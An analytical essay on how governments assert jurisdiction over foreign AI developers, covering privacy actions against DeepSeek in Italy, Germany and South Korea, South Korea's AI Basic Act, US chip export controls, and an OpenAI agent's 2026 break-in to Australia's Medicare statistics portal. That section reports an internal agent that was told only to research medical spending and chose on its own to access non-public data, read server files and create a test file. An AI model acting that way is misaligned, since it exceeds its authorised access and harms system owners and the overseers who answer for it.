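Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, whether it kept the data in China, and whether it trained its models on material scraped from the web.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from Italian app stores. It also claimed that the GDPR did not cover its activities. Garante privacy's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that the app was gone by 30 January but that existing users could still use the chatbot through the website. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations only because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks".

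The website undermined DeepSeek's legal argument, because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, that it stored data in China without adequate safeguards, and that it had no EU representative. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so to comply fully DeepSeek would have had to shut out its Italian users. The Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek and did not require Italian internet providers to block the site.

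OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in March 2023, when the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, rewrote its privacy notices and let people object to the use of their data for training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek should have followed this example, but it is less encouraging than they suggest. Although cooperating restored OpenAI's service, the Garante still fined the company €15 million in December 2024 for its early practices. OpenAI appealed the fine.

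### Pressure from Athens and Berlin

DeepSeek did make some changes in Europe. It added a European section to its privacy policy on 14 February. On 28 May, one week after the Greek regulator ordered it to appoint an EU representative, it appointed Prighter, a Viennese firm. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators get faster results when they demand something narrow that a company has clearly either done or not done. That seems right, though DeepSeek could also meet this demand at little expense.

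On 6 May, Berlin's privacy commissioner asked DeepSeek to bring its transfers of data to China into line with EU law, stop them, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the Digital Services Act. Unlike DeepSeek, both companies have large European businesses that a regulator can reach, but such a report is not an order to remove the app. The companies left it up, and Germans could still download it in January 2026.

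Apple and Google may have had a good reason to hesitate. Christakis argues that the commissioner relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, because the European regulators' own guidelines do not count a foreign company's collection of data directly from its users as a transfer abroad. App store operators have little wish to settle such legal questions for a regulator. Even if Apple and Google had removed the app, the website would have remained available.

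The Italian order was still in force in late January 2026. By then DeepSeek, which had denied operating in Italy, had made binding promises about its service to Italian users. It made them to a different Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law. The AGCM had objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users that its chatbot could make things up. On 16 December 2025 it accepted DeepSeek's promises to improve those warnings, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing such errors, Reuters reported when the AGCM announced the outcome in April 2026. The AGCM closed the case without a fine or a finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

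### Ten weeks in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent DeepSeek its questions on 31 January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025) reports that DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had partly overlooked Korean law when it launched worldwide. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on 15 February, on the PIPC's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025), so the suspension was milder than the Italian order.

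The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or asking for their consent. One of them, Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the service. The PIPC saw no need to send whole prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

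Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek also added age checks, fixed security flaws and removed a clause about recording users' typing rhythms, which it said it had never done.

| Step | South Korea | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's first questions | 31 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 (Italy) |
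| Local representative | 10 February | 28 May |
| Privacy terms for the region | Submitted 28 March | Published 14 February |
| Choice to keep prompts out of training | 17 March | No clear option by January 2026 |
| App in local stores | Back on 28 April | Withdrawn in Italy, available in Germany |

The PIPC ended its inspection with a "corrective recommendation", which a company may reject. If the company accepts within ten days, the recommendation becomes as binding as an order, and the company must report on its progress within sixty days. DeepSeek brought the app back on 28 April, four days after the findings. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance of the recommendation as partial. The PIPC had told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, and an official said that the regulator could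 not confirm the deletion until it received the relevant material.

That deletion of prompts is the part of the settlement that is hardest for Seoul to check, because it concerns another company's servers in China. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. MLex's *South Korea privacy regulator says follow-up checks show 95% implementation rate* (2026) reports the PIPC's announcement in May 2026 that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans for, about 95 per cent of the corrective measures due in the second half of 2025. That figure covers 93 organisations and does not show whether the prompts were deleted.

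### Why DeepSeek cooperated with one and not the other

Christakis and Raj attribute part of the difference to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. The PIPC had fined the Chinese retailer AliExpress 1.97 billion won (about $1.4 million) in 2024, and in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay it had required the deletion of a model built on data sent unlawfully to China, as IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* recounts. But the Garante's record was at least as alarming for a chatbot company. The Garante had forced ChatGPT offline, and it had fined OpenAI the month before it wrote to DeepSeek.

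South Korea's rules on local representatives are also cited as an explanation. The country tightened them in April 2025, requiring a foreign company with a Korean business unit to appoint that unit as its representative instead of an outside firm. This change explains little, because DeepSeek had appointed its agent and withdrawn its app two months earlier.

Christakis and Raj give most weight to DeepSeek's interest in the Korean market. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March 2025 that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important", as Asia Business Daily reported, but companies tend to tell regulators such things. Christakis and Raj compare South Korea with individual European countries, but the GDPR applies across the whole EU, so by defying Italy DeepSeek risked trouble throughout a much larger market.

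The company's size is another possible reason, as Christakis and Raj acknowledge. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and regulators in about a dozen countries contacted it or began looking into it within a few weeks. That could well explain why it did not appoint a European representative until May. It does not explain why DeepSeek denied that European law applied, since asking the Garante for more time would have been no more work. The denial may have been hasty. DeepSeek answered Italy in a day, but it had two weeks before it admitted fault in South Korea, and by then it had seen what happened in Italy.

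Diplomacy may have helped too. The PIPC sought DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels in early February, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. The PIPC also lists a meeting with the Chinese government on 28 May among its announcements, but the app had already returned by then.

The burden of each demand seems a better explanation than any of these. South Korea let existing users stay and allowed DeepSeek to keep sending data to China if it had a legal basis and told users. Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data altogether. Berlin objected that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held in China. DeepSeek could not change that, and could avoid it only by keeping European data elsewhere. DeepSeek did what the Greek regulator and the AGCM wanted, and both had asked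 for something easy to do. This explanation also has a weakness, because the Garante had accepted modest changes from OpenAI and might have accepted them from DeepSeek.

If cost is the main reason, a safety regulator should expect more cooperation over warnings and paperwork than over anything that delays a release or requires retraining.

### What the adoption figures can show

Christakis and Raj also ask whether regulation slowed DeepSeek's spread. They report estimates of its market share from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, published in January 2026:

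| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe, and Christakis and Raj attribute part of that to regulation. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the share was also low in the United States, where most restrictions covered only government devices and networks. The government had debated barring the public from the service, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). The differences in share may mostly reflect what else people could use, since most of the countries at the top of the table have little or no access to American chatbots. In parts of Africa the attraction was probably price, and some Chinese phones come with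 DeepSeek installed.

A better test would compare DeepSeek's use in Italy before and after the order with its use in a similar country that issued no such order, such as Spain. Christakis and Raj give no figure for Italy or South Korea. Microsoft sells competing AI products, and its president used the estimates to warn Western governments about Chinese competition.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. The orders in Italy and South Korea did not restrict these downloads of model weights. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, since a company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a student might download it and never use it.

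### The app and the weights

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Suppose a company in Busan downloads them, runs the model on its own servers and sells a chatbot to Korean law firms. The lawyers' questions stay in Korea and DeepSeek never sees them, so most of the PIPC's complaints about the app don't apply. Ko called the use of open-source models "something to be encouraged" while DeepSeek's app was still suspended. India's technology minister also proposed hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

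For a regulator worried about what the model can do, local hosting makes the problem worse. If the model gives useful help with a nerve agent, it will do so whether the server is in Busan or Hangzhou. The regulator can order the Busan company to filter the answers or close the service, but DeepSeek has no service there to suspend and may not know the company exists. If DeepSeek released a safer version, each host would decide whether to install it. A fine on the developer, which the EU AI Act allows in some cases, would not change copies already downloaded.

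A government has the most control over its own offices. In October 2026 the United States ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to carry out the ban. China's commerce ministry complained that the ban violated an understanding between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Blasting News' *Cina* (2026). The Department of Energy's restrictions had already extended beyond the app to DeepSeek's downloadable models. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following the department's requirements, banned those models from devices the department owned.

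Private companies have more freedom, and some American ones build on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Qwen, a model family from China's Alibaba, and called it fast and cheap. Christakis and Raj cite a Stanford analysis that found 63 per cent of newly adapted models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones by September 2025.

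The US government could keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure without claiming jurisdiction over China. Airbnb is in the United States, and the government can set conditions for its contractors wherever a model comes from. But it would be regulating the models' users, who did not train them and may understand their risks poorly. American companies would also have to pay to replace the models. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away would lose little direct revenue and would have no new duty to test its next model.

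### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The PIPC had to use a privacy law against DeepSeek. Since 22 January 2026, South Korea has had a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which the science ministry enforces. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is close to the effects doctrine, but unlike the American antitrust statute, Article 4 does not require the effect to be direct, substantial or foreseeable.

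The clause may be narrower than it looks, because Article 4 mentions only users, whom the Act defines as people who receive an AI product or service. The Act has a separate term for people whose lives, safety or basic rights AI significantly affects. If someone abroad used a foreign model to attack a hospital in Daegu, the patients would not be the model's users, so the ministry would have to argue that the attack affected the Korean market.

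A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

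The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf, for example by submitting the results of its safety work. If the representative breaches these duties, the law treats the breach as the company's. A small laboratory that publishes a powerful model for free could fall below all three thresholds.

The Act's main safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations that also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

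R1's training computation was well below the Korean and European thresholds. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses per token (a piece of text) and by the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model underlying R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the Korean threshold and a third of the European one. R1's additional training would not have closed that gap. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore build a model that alarms governments without incurring the safety duties tied to these thresholds.

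A company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to appoint a required representative, failing to tell users about AI when the Act requires it, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest would come in late January 2027. During this grace period, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

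Such a fine would not worry a large foreign developer, even if the ministry could collect it. But the PIPC got DeepSeek to make changes without fining it, and the science ministry could try the same approach with a developer that wants Korean customers. If the developer only publishes weights, the ministry can turn to the company in Busan, whose offices it can inspect without asking the Chinese government.

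## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

South Korea could bargain with DeepSeek because the company wanted Korean users. Australia had a harder case in June 2026, when an AI agent broke into a government website. The agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, and nobody in Australia had prompted it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

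### How the news reached Canberra

The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public data.

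OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
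| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
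| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the break-in and another four to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agent's attack on Hugging Face in July. It says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

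OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Kwon said the models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). The portal was one of at least four Australian government systems OpenAI's models had reached, and the company later reported a sixth site.

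The Albanese government called the disclosure inadequate, which is fair. But Services Australia then took five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

### No customer and no sale

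A law that applies only when someone supplies a model to a local customer would not have covered this incident. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, but it had not sold anyone there the model that broke into the portal. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar gap. They depend on a model being placed on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether they cover models that developers use only internally. The EU's separate rule on outputs would not obviously help either, since the agent's research was for OpenAI's own employees.

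An effects test fits this incident much better. The agent read and wrote files on an Australian agency's server, and no customer or criminal stood between OpenAI and the result. Even an American court that required an immediate consequence could call that effect direct. The effect was less clearly substantial. Albanese described the direct implications as minor, so a statute copied from American antitrust law might not have covered the incident.

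Australia could also base jurisdiction on whether the company does business there. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that the planned duties would fall on frontier AI companies "operating in Australia". If those duties covered everything such a company develops, selling a chatbot in Australia could make OpenAI answerable for its unreleased models too. The rule would not cover a laboratory with no Australian business, however much damage its agents did in Australia.

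### The computer offences

Australia could claim jurisdiction over the break-in under existing law. The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under the general sentencing formula, a company can instead be fined up to A$198,000, at the rate in force in June 2026.

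These offences have "extended geographical jurisdiction", so they cover conduct entirely outside Australia if a result of it occurs at least partly in Australia. The result does not have to be substantial. A foreign defendant can escape liability if the country where it acted has no corresponding offence, but the United States has one in its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Attorney-General must also consent before a foreigner's prosecution for conduct abroad can go ahead, which lets the government consider the diplomatic consequences.

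OpenAI could argue that the files were not "restricted" if the agent reached them through a page open to the public. The bigger obstacle for prosecutors is the company's state of mind, because they must prove that OpenAI intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised.

If a researcher had told the agent to break into the portal, the researcher would have committed the offence, and OpenAI might have too if its managers had permitted it. OpenAI says the agent was only instructed to research medical spending, and chose the target and the method itself. The Code can attribute the acts of a company's employees, officers and agents to the company, but "agent" here almost certainly means a person or a firm, not software.

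Prosecutors would have two arguments. First, the Code lets them prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, and giving an agent internet access without ordinary safeguards might be evidence of such a culture. Second, people legally intend a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a developer operating on that scale may know that some of its agents will break into something. But a court would probably want proof of more specific knowledge, closer to knowing that an agent would break into this portal.

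Recklessness would be easier to prove, but it is not enough for the access offence. Under the Code, people are reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it without justification. After the incidents of summer 2026, a frontier developer could hardly deny knowing of this risk. A more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who modify data and are reckless about whether this impairs the data or its security. But they must also know that the modification is unauthorised, and a small test file may not have impaired anything.

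### Why there were no charges

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 24 September Albanese promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. The government also ordered a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) and other agencies. The questions in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

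By 10 November the Guardian had reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Ministers did not clearly explain why. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

The most likely reason is that intention and knowledge are hard to prove. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, hinted at this when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

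Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," said Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Walsh is right, but his comparison also shows a gap in the law. If a human researcher had broken into the portal without being told to, police could have charged the researcher, though the employer might well have been innocent. The employer may also be innocent when software does the same thing, which would leave nobody to charge.

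### What the government plans

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the plan that ministers announced the same day and want to legislate in 2027. A new regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that break safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Bot Mutiny's list of possible duties also includes security controls throughout development and deployment, so the law could cover a model before its release.

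A duty to notify quickly would be easy for a developer in California to obey, and OpenAI accepts that it reported too late. Australian law already gives some companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If a similar deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 15 August, almost four weeks before it sent the email.

But a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed this one. An Australian regulator also cannot easily tell when a developer overseas first knew of an incident. The review therefore suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses, much as existing rules limit how the government may use what a company tells it after a cyberattack. Leniency policies encourage cartel members to confess in a similar way.

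The Australian AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. It could test ChatGPT from Australia without OpenAI's help, but that would reveal little about an internal agent with fewer safeguards. To test that agent, it would need access from OpenAI, and American controls on frontier models could limit what the company may share. The institute would also need enough skilled testers, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked ministers where those people were in the plan.

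The review recommended considering criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new rules. It also proposed a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" would commit this offence if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew about it beforehand.

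葉 (2026), in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, traces Australia's proposed AI offence to Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, which makes companies liable for bribes that people pay on their behalf. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. Unlike bribery laws, which depend on a person having committed a crime, the AI offence would depend on what the model did.

葉 also says that a company would have to prove its precautions were adequate, as it must under the bribery laws. The published recommendation does not settle this question, which matters a great deal when the evidence is abroad. To prove that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, prosecutors would need test records and internal messages from California. Requiring OpenAI to prove that its safeguards were reasonable would give it a strong incentive to produce those records itself.

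Parliament would also have to define "harmful conduct". An agent that reads program files and leaves a test file has broken into a computer, but it may not have harmed anyone in the ordinary sense. Albanese did not directly say whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The wording could also cover a developer that publishes a model's weights if a stranger then removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital. A court would then have to decide whether reasonable steps included keeping the weights private.

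The new offence could discourage companies from reporting incidents, since an early report might be the first evidence against them. The protections for disclosure would have to be strong enough that companies would still report, but not so strong that a developer could avoid punishment by reporting every incident after it happened.

### What Australia can use against OpenAI

Even if Australia won a case, it might not be able to collect the fine. American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce it, so Australia would have to rely on OpenAI's property and business in Australia. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would open an office in Sydney, and it has paying customers there and elsewhere in the country. But a local subsidiary is not normally liable for its parent's debts, so Parliament would have to make it liable or let the government claim money that Australian customers owe the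 parent. Government agencies could also stop buying OpenAI's products, although those purchases are probably a small part of its worldwide revenue.

Data centres may give Australia more influence. In December 2025 OpenAI joined the Australian company NextDC in planning a 612-megawatt centre in Sydney. As of late September 2026 the project still needed approval from New South Wales. Anthropic's planned centre in Queensland needed approval from the state and from the federal board that reviews foreign investment. Abigail Boyd, a Greens politician who chairs a New South Wales inquiry into data centres, said the state should consider the social harms of AI when deciding on such projects.

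This influence has limits. New South Wales decides on the Sydney project, but the federal government would write the AI law. A court might also overturn a planning refusal meant as punishment for hacking. Refusal would hurt NextDC as well as OpenAI, and Australian governments want the investment, which economists expect to reach A$150 billion across the country by 2030. The threat of refusal is most credible before construction starts, although a finished centre would give Australia something to seize.

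Extradition offers less, because it applies to people and nobody at OpenAI seems to have personally intended the break-in. Australia and the United States have used it for online crime before. In 2007 Australia extradited Hew Griffiths, who had helped lead a software piracy group from New South Wales and had never been to the United States, and an American court sentenced him to 51 months. But Griffiths had knowingly taken part in the piracy. The proposed offence would not help Australia extradite an executive, because it applies to companies and the United States has no equivalent.

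Australia could instead sue in California for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, much as Denmark sued in London over tax fraud. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows foreign governments to sue for their losses, but it generally requires intentional access and excludes claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim would not require intent, though the damages would probably be trivial for OpenAI.

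Because Australia is allied with the United States, its police can use a mutual assistance treaty to ask American authorities to obtain OpenAI's records for a criminal case. European regulators lack this advantage with Chinese developers. The alliance also gives the US government ways to press Australia. The Trump administration already objects to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its plan to charge platforms for news, and called new online safety proposals censorship. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks Australian ministers either do not expect retaliation over AI or have decided that voters' concerns matter more.

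So far Australia has obtained an apology, a promise of money for cyber defences and a local response task force without fining or charging anyone. OpenAI had good reason to offer these because its data centre was awaiting approval. A foreign laboratory with no plans in Australia would have had less reason to report the break-in, which Services Australia does not seem to have noticed until OpenAI's email.

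## American export controls: reaching developers through what they need

Australia had little leverage over OpenAI beyond the company's plans there. The United States can also put pressure on a foreign developer through its suppliers, because factories almost everywhere use American technology to make advanced AI chips. It can restrict the supply of those chips without showing that a model's output has affected anyone in America.

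### How a foreign chip comes under American law

Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that have never been in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, sets out several versions of the rule in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

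Take a Singaporean firm that designs an AI chip, has a Taiwanese factory make it, and sells it to a Beijing laboratory for a data centre in Jakarta. No American company is involved. Under the version for advanced chips, the seller has to ask four things:

1. **How did the factory make the chip?** It is a "direct product" if it came directly from certain American technology or software. It also counts if an essential machine in the factory, even a testing machine, is itself a product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory has one.
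2. **What kind of chip is it?** The chip, or the computer containing it, must fall into one of the listed categories.
3. **Who will get it?** The rule covers certain destinations. It also covers sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.
4. **Does this sale need a licence?** Once the chip is under American law, the seller checks the licensing rules separately. An advanced AI chip for a Chinese-owned company generally needs one.

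The Singaporean firm would therefore have to apply to Washington. If Washington refused, the Beijing laboratory would not get its chips, even though no American official had sued, fined or visited it. The supplier takes the legal risk, as the hard-drive maker Seagate did when it sold drives to the Chinese company Huawei. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over those sales. The drives were ordinary products, but Seagate had made them abroad with equipment that brought them under a version of the rule aimed at Huawei.

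Suppliers can only refuse customers they recognise. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

### The data centre rule of November 2026

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in places like Malaysia, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the chips. A new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there.

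Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre could therefore let Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s without a licence.

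That is still a useful amount. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same score as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 757 H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048, so an overseas data centre would now need a licence to rent it that cluster. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over data centres that operate as one, because the rule counts them together. It could rent from unconnected sites, but chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly.

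The rule also covers chips already delivered. American export regulations treat a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is, so the operator of a data centre in Johor may need a licence if it takes on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works best against operators that want to buy more American chips.

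Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption is hard to police because companies can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a model within a day.

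Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The loss may be only partial, because BIS reviews licence applications case by case and may still grant some.

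### What the controls have achieved

The United States has far more computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The controls probably account for much of Huawei's difficulty, since they also restrict the chipmaking machines that Chinese factories need.

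The gap between the models is much smaller. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates it at only several months for advanced open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. On 23 November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. Chip restrictions are less likely to stop a developer that needs less computing power for the same result.

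Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). American models' answers are thus another input for Chinese developers, and one that American companies can restrict themselves. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's larger model, GLM-5.5, is late partly because defences against distillation have improved.

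American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H100. This makes it difficult to tell how far Chinese developers would have fallen behind under strict controls. The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not kept them from building models close to the frontier.

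### Legal objections and China's reply

The United States claims jurisdiction wherever its technology goes, though technology is not one of the usual bases for jurisdiction. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made using American technology. The European Community answered that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain used its new Protection of Trading Interests Act to order British suppliers to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measures that November.

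Washington can instead argue that it is protecting its own security, which is an accepted basis for jurisdiction. The argument is reasonable for chips that could help a foreign army design weapons. It is weaker for the versions of the rule that can stop a foreign company from selling ordinary hard drives or laptops to a listed buyer. In November 2025 Washington also suspended for one year its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned at least half of. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Washington may have traded away a real security measure for something it needed more, but the trade makes it harder to argue that the measure was essential.

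The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and critics also say that an agency cannot use those words to give itself jurisdiction over foreign goods. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" the Bureau of Industry and Security's view of the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. But American judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Foreign governments have no better forum, because the United States no longer accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction and has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

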